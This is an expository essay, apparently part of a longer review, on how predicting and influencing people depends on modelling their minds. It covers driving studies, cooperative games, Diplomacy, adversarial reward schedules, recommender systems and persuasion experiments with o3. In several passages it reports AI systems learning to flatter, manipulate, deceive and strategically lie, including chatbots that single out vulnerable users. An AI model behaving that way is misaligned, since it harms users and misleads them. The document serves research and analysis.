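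A version of the Sally–Anne test would distinguish a predictor that models the participant's mental state from one that tracks only the machines. Researchers could add a sentence to the transcript saying that someone has secretly swapped the two machines. The first predictor should still predict that the participant will choose her old favourite, at least until she starts losing, while the second should predict that she will switch at once. Researchers could also look for *V* inside the model and change it, as Prakash and colleagues did with the drinks in their stories. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, Centaur's makers plan to look inside it for patterns that correspond to particular ways of making decisions.

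## Why influencing people tests a model harder than predicting them

Centaur predicted choices that people had already made, so its predictions couldn't affect them. A teacher, a salesman or a driver changing lanes has the harder task of predicting how someone will respond to an action not yet taken, and may want a response that the other person would rarely give otherwise. A model that very accurately predicts what people do when left alone can be useless for this.

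### Observing and intervening

To illustrate the problem, Ho and colleagues describe Harold, who wants lunch from the Lebanese food truck. He leaves his office by the south door only when he believes the truck is in the south lot, so anyone who sees him use that door can predict where he is going. Today the truck is in the south lot, but Harold thinks it is in the north one. If his friend Grace urges him to use the south door, he will go through it and then head for the north lot.

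Suppose Harold believes the truck is in the south lot on 30% of days. The probability that he goes there, given that Grace *sees* him use the south door, is

P(*south lot* | *door*) = Σ P(*south lot* | *door*, *belief*) × P(*belief* | *door*)

where the sum covers the two places he might think the truck is. His choice of door reveals what he believes, so the answer is 100%. If Grace instead *makes* him use that door, by locking the other one every day, the last term changes:

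P(*south lot* | do(*door*)) = Σ P(*south lot* | *door*, *belief*) × P(*belief*)

Locking a door doesn't alter what Harold believes about the truck, so the answer falls to 30%.

To change where Harold goes, Grace has to change something that his choice depends on. She could tell him to look out of the south window, from which he can see the truck. She needs a causal theory of mind to think of this, one in which Harold's belief affects where he walks and seeing the truck would change that belief. An associative theory of mind, which only links signs of mental states to behaviour, gives her no reason to prefer the window to the door. A causal theory also lets her work out that getting Harold to the south lot takes both a belief and a desire, but that changing either is enough to keep him away from the north lot.

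Grace's task gets harder if she doesn't want their officemate Luke to find out where the truck is. Ho and colleagues suggest she could announce free T-shirts in the south lot, knowing that Harold would want one and Luke wouldn't. A record of Harold's past lunches probably wouldn't include such an announcement. Planners often try to bring about events that would otherwise be rare, and past data contain the least information about those events.

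Grace could manage without a theory of mind if she had tried many things on Harold and remembered what worked. But she would have to choose carefully when to try them. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) describes the same problem for assistants that prompt drivers to pay attention or take the wheel. If an assistant mostly prompts responsive drivers, or drivers in easy traffic, its prompts will seem to help even if they do nothing. The paper therefore recommends recording how the assistant decided when to intervene, including when it decided to stay silent.

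### Lucas's critique

Harold's use of the south door never affected which lot he went to. But even a regularity that reflects a real effect can break once someone relies on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. It seemed to mean that governments could get more jobs by accepting more inflation.

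Suppose that unemployment really depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

*unemployment* = 5% − 0.5 × (*inflation* − *expected inflation*)

When people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation lowers unemployment from 5% to 4%, perhaps because firms mistake the general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods and hire more workers. An economist who fits a line to such years will correctly find that two extra points of inflation go with one point less unemployment. But if the government then aims for 4% inflation every year, people will come to expect it, and unemployment will return to 5%.

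More generally, Lucas argued that people base their decisions partly on the policies they face, so a new policy can change the behaviour that the old data describe. A short trial may not reveal this, because one year of surprise inflation would work as the model predicted. Similarly, a charity that lit a red lamp outside Steve's house might well get a larger donation on the first morning, but if it lit the lamp every morning, he would probably stop believing it was a message from God.

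The critique supports modelling what people want and expect, because these parts of a model can still hold when the policy changes. It doesn't show that such models always predict better. Many economists ignore it, and how much it matters depends on how far behaviour shifts. If expectations change slowly, or the new policy is much like the old one, the old regularity may still predict well enough. A model with wrong assumptions about people's expectations can also predict worse than a simple trend.

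### Three ways to merge

In driving, forecasts based on a car's movement and the shape of the road work well in many conditions, according to *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019), but they fail when an autonomous car is trying to merge into dense traffic, where other drivers respond to it. Engineers therefore also ask a conditional question, which *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) phrases as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

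It is hard to tell from recordings of ordinary traffic how one driver's action affects others. Drivers often pull out because they see someone slowing down for them, so a model trained on recordings may overestimate how often pulling out *makes* people slow down. Another method, used in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), is to run a learned model of drivers in a simulation and change what one car does. In the paper's demonstration, the real traffic unfolded much like the unaltered simulation. Nobody could check the altered simulation this way, because no one had actually driven like that.

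*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) avoided this difficulty by simulating the human driver as well as the robot car. The robot starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, ahead of the driver. Two trucks block the middle and right lanes further on, so it has to move left. The driver will slow down to make room if the robot merges in front of her, whereas it would lose time by waiting for her to pass.

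They compared three designs. The first has no model of the driver and learns by trial and error which of its own actions earn the most reward. The second uses a black-box predictor, a neural network that takes the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan and predicts what the driver will do. The third assumes that the driver is trying to avoid other cars, stay in her lane and on the road, drive smoothly and make progress. It uses a form of inverse planning to learn how much she cares about each goal. It can then work out her best response to any plan the robot might follow, and the robot chooses the plan that turns out best for itself.

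Before the test, both models learned from data on the driver alone on the road. Swamy and colleagues then trained the black-box model in three different ways.

| Design | Further training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the driver | The robot's own trial and error | Far worse than the others, even with thousands of times more data |
| Black-box model | The robot driving near her at constant speed | No improvement |
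| Black-box model | The robot following its own plans | No improvement |
| Black-box model | Its own plans, plus examples of ideal driving | Caught up, with about ten times the data |
| Goal-based model | The robot driving near her at constant speed | Good from the start, then better |

At the start, the black-box and goal-based models made very similar predictions about the driver, but those predictions responded differently to changes in the robot's plan. The black-box model was trained only on data of her driving alone, so its predictions hardly depended on the robot, and the robot planned to let her pass. The goal-based model included her wish to avoid collisions, so it predicted that she would slow down if the robot moved in front of her. An ordinary test of predictive accuracy would have missed this difference, which was the most important one between the models.

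It may seem surprising that the black-box robot didn't learn from its own driving. Suppose that merging in front is worth 10 points if the driver yields and −20 if she doesn't, and that waiting is worth 4. If *p* is the probability that she yields, merging is better when

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 4

which means that *p* must be above 0.8. If she would actually yield 95% of the time, merging is worth 8.5 points on average. But a robot that starts with an estimate of 10% will wait. She then drives past, just as its model predicted, and it gets no evidence about what she would have done if it had merged. It can continue like this forever, predicting correctly and driving badly.

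Swamy and colleagues broke this cycle by giving the black-box model data from a robot that already knew the best way to drive. They admit that this is a kind of cheating, but suggest that recordings of people merging around each other might serve the same purpose. They report that this version matched the goal-based robot's performance but still waited, on average, for the driver to pass.

The goal-based robot had an advantage too. In this part of the study, the simulated driver worked exactly as the robot's model assumed, with the same list of goals. The model also gave some weight to avoiding collisions before it had any data on her near another car. Data from a driver alone on the road can't show how much she cares about avoiding collisions, so the weight presumably depended on how the researchers had set up the training. They acknowledge that with a different starting point, and no data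 in which the robot influenced her, the goal-based robot might have got stuck as well.

### When wrong assumptions did no harm

Real drivers won't fit the robot's model exactly, so Swamy and colleagues changed the simulated driver in eight ways without updating the model to match. One driver had blind spots, and another planned only one step ahead. A third swerved out of her lane if the robot even angled towards it. The most hostile driver tried to stay in front of the robot.

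The goal-based robot still did better at first with every driver the researchers reported on. Given enough data, the black-box robot matched it with most drivers but never overtook it. The goal-based model also did better when trained on the original driver and tested on the altered ones.

This wasn't always because its predictions were better. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the hostile driver would slow down a lot to let the robot in, so the robot merged in front of her. Merging was actually worthwhile over the whole journey, but not over the short distance the robot planned for, so a more accurate prediction would have kept it waiting. Some of the other altered drivers were slower, which made merging easier.

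In another task, the same two errors might make each other worse. Swamy and colleagues expect that a black-box model would usually perform best eventually, given enough data of the right kind. The study's most serious limitation is that the researchers simulated every driver and chose how each one would depart from the model. It therefore shows how a predictor can get stuck, but not how often this would happen with real people.

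### Cooking with strangers

Researchers have tested similar questions with real people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen, where they put ingredients in pots, wait for the soup to cook, and then serve it. They score as a team, so each does better by anticipating the other.

Programs have become extremely strong at games such as Go by playing against themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this may not work when the players are on the same side. In one example, a program expects its opponent to play perfectly and chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In a matching cooperative game, the program expects its partner to play perfectly and chooses a move that should earn them both 8, but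 they get only 1 because the partner makes a mistake.

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents only with copies of themselves or with other agents. They trained others with a human model, a neural network that had learned to copy players from about eight games between people in each kitchen. The first kind played very well with each other but badly with a second human model kept for testing. In one kitchen, an agent of the first kind used only the top pot and waited for its soup while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, where the players walked around a central counter, it kept going one way and bumping into people until they gave in.

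Sixty people then played with the agents. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people adapted. Some learned to keep out of the way when an agent was about to deliver soup by its usual route.

This supports modelling people, but the model that helped was a black-box predictor. It had no representation of what players believed or wanted, and in two of the kitchens it imitated them poorly. It also behaved more randomly than a self-trained agent, so it might have helped simply by exposing its partner to more situations, whether or not it resembled people. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a single agent in many different kitchens.

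Later work suggests that variety among training partners matters a great deal. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent with all of these as partners. In games with 114 people, this agent scored higher than agents trained with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner. Leaving out the less skilled versions cut its deliveries per game from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated human, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. The researchers had only five games per kitchen for the human model and kept half of them for testing, so a better model might have narrowed the gap.

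Training an agent with varied partners helps only if some of them behave as people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, although onion soup takes fewer moves. Agents trained for the highest score all make onion soup, so a partner trained only with them never learns to help someone who prefers tomatoes, and it spoils her soup. The paper proposes adding practice partners with a wider range of preferences. The designer still has to think of the right preferences, whereas someone who considered what the player was trying to do could infer her preference from seeing her carry tomatoes.

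*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed different conventions. In one kitchen, the agent scored higher with people than an expert human partner did. A more recent method also varies the kitchens during training.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a population of agents across many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to work with them. When 73 people played in two kitchens that this agent had not trained in, it scored higher than five rival agents, including the one trained on different conventions, and the players rated it the most adaptable.

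### Whether the agents model their partners

These agents may have learned to model their partners without anyone designing them to. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which depends partly on what the partner does. They could tell from the agent's internal activity whether an artificial partner was a beginner or an expert, and the agent behaved differently with each. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but finished filling another pot itself if its partner was not. When the agent worked with people, its internal estimate of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported. It did not seem to track exactly what a particular partner intended to do next.

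Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied when agents form models of their partners. Their agents worked with simulated partners who were faster at preparing ingredients or at serving soup. Only some agents could decide which job the partner did. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the partner's speed at each job from an agent's memory. The classifiers worked much better for agents that could assign the jobs, even though the others had met the same range of partners.

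This is good evidence that the need to influence a partner encourages an agent to model that partner. But speed and skill are not beliefs or desires, and an agent could learn how fast its partner chops onions the same way it might learn how fast a pot boils.

### Diplomacy

A kitchen allows only a few ways of working together. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres and move at the same time, so they need to support each other's armies while deciding whom to trust. In the version researchers have studied most, players can't talk and have to show their intentions through their moves.

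An earlier program called DORA learned no-press Diplomacy by playing itself. It was better than people at a two-player version, but in the full game it did badly with anyone except copies of itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that is safe against any opponent. When players need to cooperate, there may be countless conventions that would work, and people use only a few of them. For example, an agent that learned to communicate only by playing itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

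Their solution was to assume that players look for good moves but tend to stick to those that people usually make. Once the program's calculations have settled, the probability of a move is roughly

P(*move*) ∝ P(*move in human games*) × exp(*value* / λ)

This is the formula for noisy rationality, with 1/λ in place of β, multiplied by how often people choose each move. If people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth one point more, the formula gives B a probability of 23% with λ = 1 and 94% with λ = 0.2. The program models other players as having a range of values of λ, while using a low one itself, so it predicts that they will follow human habits more closely than it does.

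Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of the program Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. Their success depended on both the habits the model learned from records of people's games and its assumption that people were trying to win. Starting from human games and then training by self-play wasn't enough, because the program drifted away from how people play.

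### Which tasks need a mental-state model

Some attempts to influence people succeed almost whatever the model predicts. Swamy and colleagues first tried a task in which the robot drove up behind someone to make her move out of its lane. Nearly every wrong prediction still had her moving aside, so the robot chose the right plan anyway. This task couldn't be used to distinguish good models from bad ones, so they designed the merging task. A player in a two-sided contest can also often do without a model of the opponent, since a sound strategy protects her whatever the opponent does.

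Other tasks require information about people, but not necessarily about their minds. In Overcooked, an agent can do well by practicing with a wide enough range of partners, and in Diplomacy it also needs to know which conventions people follow. A black-box predictor can supply much of this information if its data include people's responses to actions like the ones the agent is considering.

A mental-state model is most useful when someone needs to get a response that is missing from the records and can't safely experiment until it appears. The black-box robot could have discovered that drivers yield by trying to merge, but on a real road it might have caused a crash. Grace would need many lunchtimes to discover the T-shirt trick by chance. A causal model lets a planner predict such responses from what a person wants and believes, though it will mislead the planner if it is wrong about those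 wants or beliefs.

Most of this evidence concerns goals, skills and habits. Both cooks in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, and the original simulated driver knew what the robot planned to do, so neither task required anyone to correct a false belief. The MindGames persuasion experiments come closer to Grace's problem. The closest case in the driving study was the driver with blind spots. The goal-based robot wrongly assumed that she could see all around her, but it still did better than the black-box robot when neither had trained with her, so it could succeed without representing what she had failed to see.

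## Steering choices without modelling beliefs

The robot car could merge in front of a driver with blind spots without representing what she had missed, but it needed a list of her goals. An anglerfish can lure prey with less information. Science Frontiers' *Fish Creates Fish* describes one from the Philippines that looks like a rock and waves a piece of its own body in front of its mouth. This bait has fins, a tail and black spots for eyes, and resembles the small fish of the region. The anglerfish eats the predatory fish that come for the bait.

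No anglerfish ever worked out what its prey would find tempting, because natural selection did the fitting. Suppose that one anglerfish in 100 has a fish-shaped bait, and that such fish leave 10% more offspring than the rest. After *n* generations,

*odds of a fish-shaped bait* = (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

so most anglerfish will have one after 49 generations.

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs thought that many animal signals work in this way. According to Hurd, they argued that when two animals have conflicting interests, exaggerated signals are attempts to make the receiver act against its own interests. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, wrote that "mind-reading is not a necessary prerequisite for the evolution of manipulation", though they thought it was probably a common one. Course notes from the College of the Holy Cross explain that by mind-reading they meant guessing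 what another animal will do, and a behaviour rule is enough for that. They also thought that animals are often open to manipulation because their senses are tuned to reading others. For example, a predator that is good at spotting small fish is easy to catch with something that looks like one.

Dawkins and Krebs expected receivers to evolve "sales resistance", leading to an arms race. But a receiver that resists also misses real opportunities. If a meal is worth 1 to a predator and being eaten is a loss of 1,000, it should still lunge at small fish as long as fewer than about one in 1,000 is bait. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) argue that people may be more open to manipulation than other species, because new tricks appear much faster in culture than in genes. Warnings can also spread quickly through a culture, so it isn't obvious whether manipulators or their targets gain more.

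A process can come to influence minds without representing them if it varies its actions, gets results that depend on how the target responds, and keeps what worked. Natural selection does this over generations. Grace did it within a friendship when Harold's smiles led her to repeat a phrase. The anglerfish's bait contains information about predators, as the shape of a key contains information about a lock, but the fish cannot use this information to work out what to do if the predators change.

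### Steering by the timing of rewards

Computers can go through this process much faster than fish. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a task in which people repeatedly choose between a square on the left and one on the right. After each choice they see a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, a program decides whether each square will pay. The program tries to make people prefer one square, the target, but it has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session.

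The researchers first fitted a small neural network to the choices of 484 people who had done the task when nobody was adapting the rewards to them. They then trained a second system, the adversary, against this network. The adversary learned by trial and error which reward timings made the network choose the target. This took hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many to run with people. Finally, 157 new people did the task. The fitted network processed each person's choices and rewards and passed a running summary to the adversary, which set the next rewards.

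These people chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% for the fitted network, so the adversary was slightly less effective with real people.

The two squares had the same number of rewards, but people didn't find equal numbers on each, because they saw only what their chosen square gave them. If the adversary places 25 rewards on the other square at moments when a person has a 10% chance of choosing it, the person will find two or three of them on average. In simulations, the adversary often began with a run of rewards on the target, then gave them less often to save some for later. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards without the person seeing them. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, and the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square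 just after they had left it.

The target probably looked better given what the participants had seen, so it would be unfair to call them irrational. The adversary gave them misleading evidence, and presumably false beliefs, although its designers had not programmed it to represent beliefs.

The adversary did depend on a model of the person, however. The fitted network's internal summary changes with each reward and determines which choice the network predicts, so part of it may work like *V*, the payout a participant expects from a slot machine. Dezfouli and colleagues studied the adversary's tactics, so their work doesn't show whether the network contains anything like *V*. Even if it does, the network learned it from the data, without anyone building in the assumption that people have expectations.

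### Mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues' second task tested self-control. On each of 350 trials, people had to press a key if they saw, for example, an orange circle, and do nothing if they saw a blue triangle, which appeared on only 10% of trials. This adversary chose when the triangles would appear but got no information about how the person was doing. Like the anglerfish's bait, it had been fitted to typical targets beforehand. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the triangles came at random. The adversary put more triangles near the end, when people were more prone to slip, but still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have put people on their guard.

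In the third task, a participant receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and sends some amount *x* to a trustee. The experimenters triple it, and the trustee returns a fraction *r*. For that round,

*participant's earnings* = 20 − *x* + 3*xr*

*trustee's earnings* = 3*x*(1 − *r*)

The adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as it could and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. Both versions trained against a network fitted to data from 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random.

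The greedy version repaid generously at first, which led people to send more, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair version returned about 30% when a participant sent 10 units, close to the one-third share that leaves both players with 20. A participant who sends less than 5 earns more than the trustee even if the trustee returns nothing, so in early rounds the fair version repaid such people generously to encourage them to send more. Each version met its own goal better than the other version or random repayment did, so the same method can serve either the person's interests or someone else's.

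The greedy version needed only some memory of the game so far and a prediction that people send more after generous repayments, even though its behaviour looks like that of a swindler who understands trust.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) applied a similar method to advice. An AI system helped a team of people over 25 rounds, and in 15 of them it could choose to give a wrong answer. A wrong answer hurts a team that relies on the system but may make the team rely on it less afterwards, so the system had to learn when to lie. One version planned with a cognitive model of how the system's influence on the team changes, which means the designers gave it an explicit model of part of the team's thinking. Another used a model fitted by machine learning, which summarised the system's record as its average performance over the last five rounds.

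*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) analysed steering in two of these tasks, the choice between two options and the test of self-control. The researchers fitted even smaller networks, with four internal units, to find where a network's preference would settle if it kept choosing an option and never got a reward. It settled at −0.24 in log-odds (a 44% chance of choosing that option again) with ordinary rewards, and at 1.11 (75%) with an adversary. The paper concludes that the adversary changes how people respond to rewards in general, rather than pushing them one choice at a time.

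That change could be reasonable, since a square that has usually started giving rewards again after a gap is worth staying with through the next one. George and colleagues also found that people's behaviour beforehand predicted how far an adversary could steer them (*r* = −0.60), and that 36% resisted. They propose detecting covert steering by fitting such a network to each user's records and flagging unusual changes. This would be useful, but it might also flag honest changes that gave users a good reason to persist.

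### The Choice Engineering Competition

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the two-square task and announced a competition to test whether numerical models of choice (choice engineering) steer people better than psychological rules of thumb (choice architecture). Each participant would make 100 choices, and each option would carry 25 rewards. Entrants to the static track had to fix the timing of every reward in advance, which can be done in about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways. Entrants to the dynamic track could submit a program that responded to each participant's choices.

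Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the difference with a simulated participant that used Q-learning, which updates *V* after each reward. The table shows how often the participant chose the target under different schedules.

| How the designer chose the schedule | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% | Not tested |
| Optimised for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
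| Optimised for a different model, CATIE | 53% | 52% |

A schedule optimised for the right model did much better than the rule of thumb, but one optimised for the wrong model did worse and hardly beat chance. How well a schedule steers people therefore also tests the model it was optimised for.

The entry that steered people most came from the dynamic track and used no numerical model of choice. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a schedule in which every second choice of the target earns a reward at first. The interval then grows to every third, fourth and fifth choice, and shortens again towards the end. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops until she returns to the target. The other option's rewards mostly appear when she should be expecting a reward from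 the target, and any left over appear in the last few trials.

Of the competition's 3,521 participants, 262 faced two nearly identical versions of this program, and they chose the target 69.8% of the time. The program only counts choices and rewards, so it has no representation of what anyone thinks. Its designers, however, used theory of mind to plan what it would do. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the idea came from watching colleagues try the task and say things like "I think I've figured out the logic". The designers guessed that people would form a theory about the pattern and test it by choosing the target again.

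Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake, and that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete. The experiment is weaker evidence for the first claim than it seems, because someone who cared only about rewards would also have come to prefer the target. Participants found about three quarters of their rewards on the target, which works out to a reward on roughly 27% of target choices and 21% of choices of the other option. A better test would keep the number of rewards the same but make the intervals irregular. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of predictability from other explanations, such as a feeling of control.

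The stakes were also tiny. Participants who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6, so following the pattern cost people three or four cents. People might explore more if the mistake were expensive.

### Why both sides could claim success

The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule used CATIE, a model that combines averages of past rewards, trends, inertia and exploration. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, whose program outperformed every other entry, present their result as evidence for qualitative insight.

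The two papers most likely compare different sets of entries. The rules treated the tracks as separate competitions, so there were two winners. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues mention that the organisers described the static track in a 2023 paper. If the 2025 paper also ranks static schedules, both results can be true, with the CATIE schedule best among those fixed in advance and the regularity program best overall.

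The difference between those two winners is weak evidence about whether numbers or intuition work better. The regularity program scored about five percentage points higher than the best static schedule, but it could respond to each participant, which added six points in Dan and Loewenstein's simulation. The gap was small within the static track, where the regularity team also entered a schedule designed by intuition. It reached about 64%, which the team reports was not significantly different from the winner. Hebrew University says that the CATIE schedule did significantly better than those based on intuition alone. Both statements could be correct if the second compares CATIE with the intuitive entries as a group.

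Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary is a fairer comparison, although it wasn't part of the competition. It reached 70% in the same task by responding to people's choices, and its designers gave it no psychological principle. The two studies had different participants, so the results don't show which method is better, but a good hunch about people and a network fitted to data from 484 people seem to have worked about equally well.

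In the competition, a schedule designed for CATIE barely steered the simulated Q-learner, but it steered real people better than the schedules designed for Q-learning did. So people probably learn more like CATIE than like a Q-learner, at least in this task.

### Learning from clicks and approval

Recommender systems choose what to show people on social media and shopping sites. A typical one predicts how likely a user is to click on, share or reply to each item, shows the items with the best predictions, and learns from how the user responds. In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The algorithm showed people more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. If provocation gets reactions, a system that keeps whatever gets a reaction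 will learn to provoke people, whether or not they are glad to have seen the post.

Two experiments suggest that the choice of posts affects what people think and feel. In a study reported in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how much partisan hostility people saw on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days, which shifted their feelings towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported that moving users from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one made some of their political views more conservative. Moving users the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because they kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. Neither experiment shows that the ranking system selected posts in order to change opinions. The system can choose posts using only a numerical profile of each user that helps predict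 clicks, and a change in opinion can be a side effect.

Chatbots can learn from approval in a similar way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In a study presented that year, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify them and treated everyone else normally.

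Flattery affects real people too. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments with about 1,600 people. Participants who got advice from a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on users' approval would therefore reward the flattery that misled them.

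Chatbots are weak evidence that an agent can influence others without modelling their minds, and the anglerfish is much better evidence. A chatbot starts as a language model trained on an enormous amount of writing about what people think and want, so it may already represent beliefs to some extent. Training on human approval then selects among things it can already do.

### Where this steering fails

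A strategy that works on one kind of learner may not work on another. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a Q-learning program, which it steered to the target 73.4% of the time. When they swapped the adversaries in simulation, the one trained for people steered the Q-learner to the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained for the Q-learner managed 58.1% against the network fitted to people. The task, the rules and the number of rewards were the same. Moving to a new task would be harder still, because learning when to reward a square doesn't teach an adversary when to show a triangle. The researchers had to collect new data and train a new system for each task.

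Steering may also fail when people realise what is happening. Suppose a researcher interrupts the two-square task to tell a participant that both squares have the same number of rewards and that a program is hiding some of them. The participant might start switching at random. The adversary cannot process the announcement. If it detects her switching, it will respond as it would to anyone who strays from the target, perhaps by putting more rewards there, which may no longer influence her. A planner with a causal theory of mind could predict the effect of the announcement before anyone made it.

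Dezfouli and colleagues recognise the more general problem of distribution shift, since their networks learned from people whom nobody was steering. They kept the networks small to limit this risk. If steering fails, they suggest refitting the network to the new data, retraining the adversary and repeating. Recommender systems that constantly learn from their users already do something like this. Noticing the trick may then protect people only until the system has learned from their reaction.

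Such learning needs many attempts, quick and measurable results, and failures that do little harm. An online platform can have all three, since it may try millions of recommendations a day and lose almost nothing when someone ignores one. But a system can learn only from the reactions it receives. If people who feel manipulated leave without saying why, it may get better at keeping the people who remain without learning why the others left.

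## Persuasion in conversation and how much it depends on reading the other person

In conversation, people can say what bothers them, so a persuader who reads others well has much more information than a website can collect from clicks, which may never show why people left. It is less clear how much successful persuaders use this information.

### Children choosing arguments

Developmental psychologists have long used persuasion to study what children understand about other minds. In studies like one by Karen Bartsch and Kamala London (2000), a child chooses between arguments, and the best choice depends on what the listener thinks. Suppose a puppet won't stroke a dog because it thinks the dog bites. "He's very gentle" and "He's very quiet" both praise the dog, but only the first addresses the puppet's worry. Older children choose the relevant argument more reliably than younger ones.

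In 2018 Candida Peterson, Virginia Slaughter and Henry Wellman let children argue in their own words. They included deaf and autistic children, who often pass theory-of-mind tests later than other children, and found that children who did better on these tests were generally more persuasive. This suggests a link, but it doesn't show that the children persuaded by working out what the listener believed, because children who are good at conversation may do well at both the tests and persuasion.

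### The MindGames task

Choosing between two arguments is too easy for adults, so Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed a harder game, MindGames, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* A persuader and a target exchange written messages about three proposals before the target picks one. In one scenario, the proposals concern AI policy, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

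In the example from Moore and colleagues' 2026 paper, the persuader wants the target to pick proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. The target wants more safety, speed and trust, but doesn't know that A would speed up development, that C would reduce safety, or that B would increase both speed and trust. Suppose each welcome effect is worth 1 point and each unwelcome one −1, and what the target already knows gives C 1 point and A and B none.

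| Facts disclosed | A | B | C | Target picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, its earlier favourite |
| A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by disclosing two facts and loses by disclosing everything. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. A persuader who makes *n* disclosures at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

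P(*win*) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the second is the chance of then including both necessary ones. Their product peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures.

In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the other, this information is hidden, so the persuader has to ask for it, work out which facts would change the target's choice, and hold back the rest. Moore and colleagues treat success in the hidden version as the sign of planning theory of mind.

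### People, o3 and three kinds of target

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal best suited to its values and the facts it had. It believed every fact it heard and answered questions truthfully, but never volunteered information. Flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second, human targets played the same role with values the researchers assigned them, and could earn a bonus for choosing well. In the third, human targets followed their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

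The persuaders were either people or o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The table shows how often they won, with the number of games in brackets.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | People | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% (202) | 6% (about 200) |
| Rational bot | Shown | 22% (199) | 65% (about 200) |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% (44) | 51% (43) |
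| Person with assigned values | Shown | 35% (62) | 66% (35) |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 37% (57) | 43% (23) |
| Person with their own values | Shown | 54% (48) | 94% (18) |

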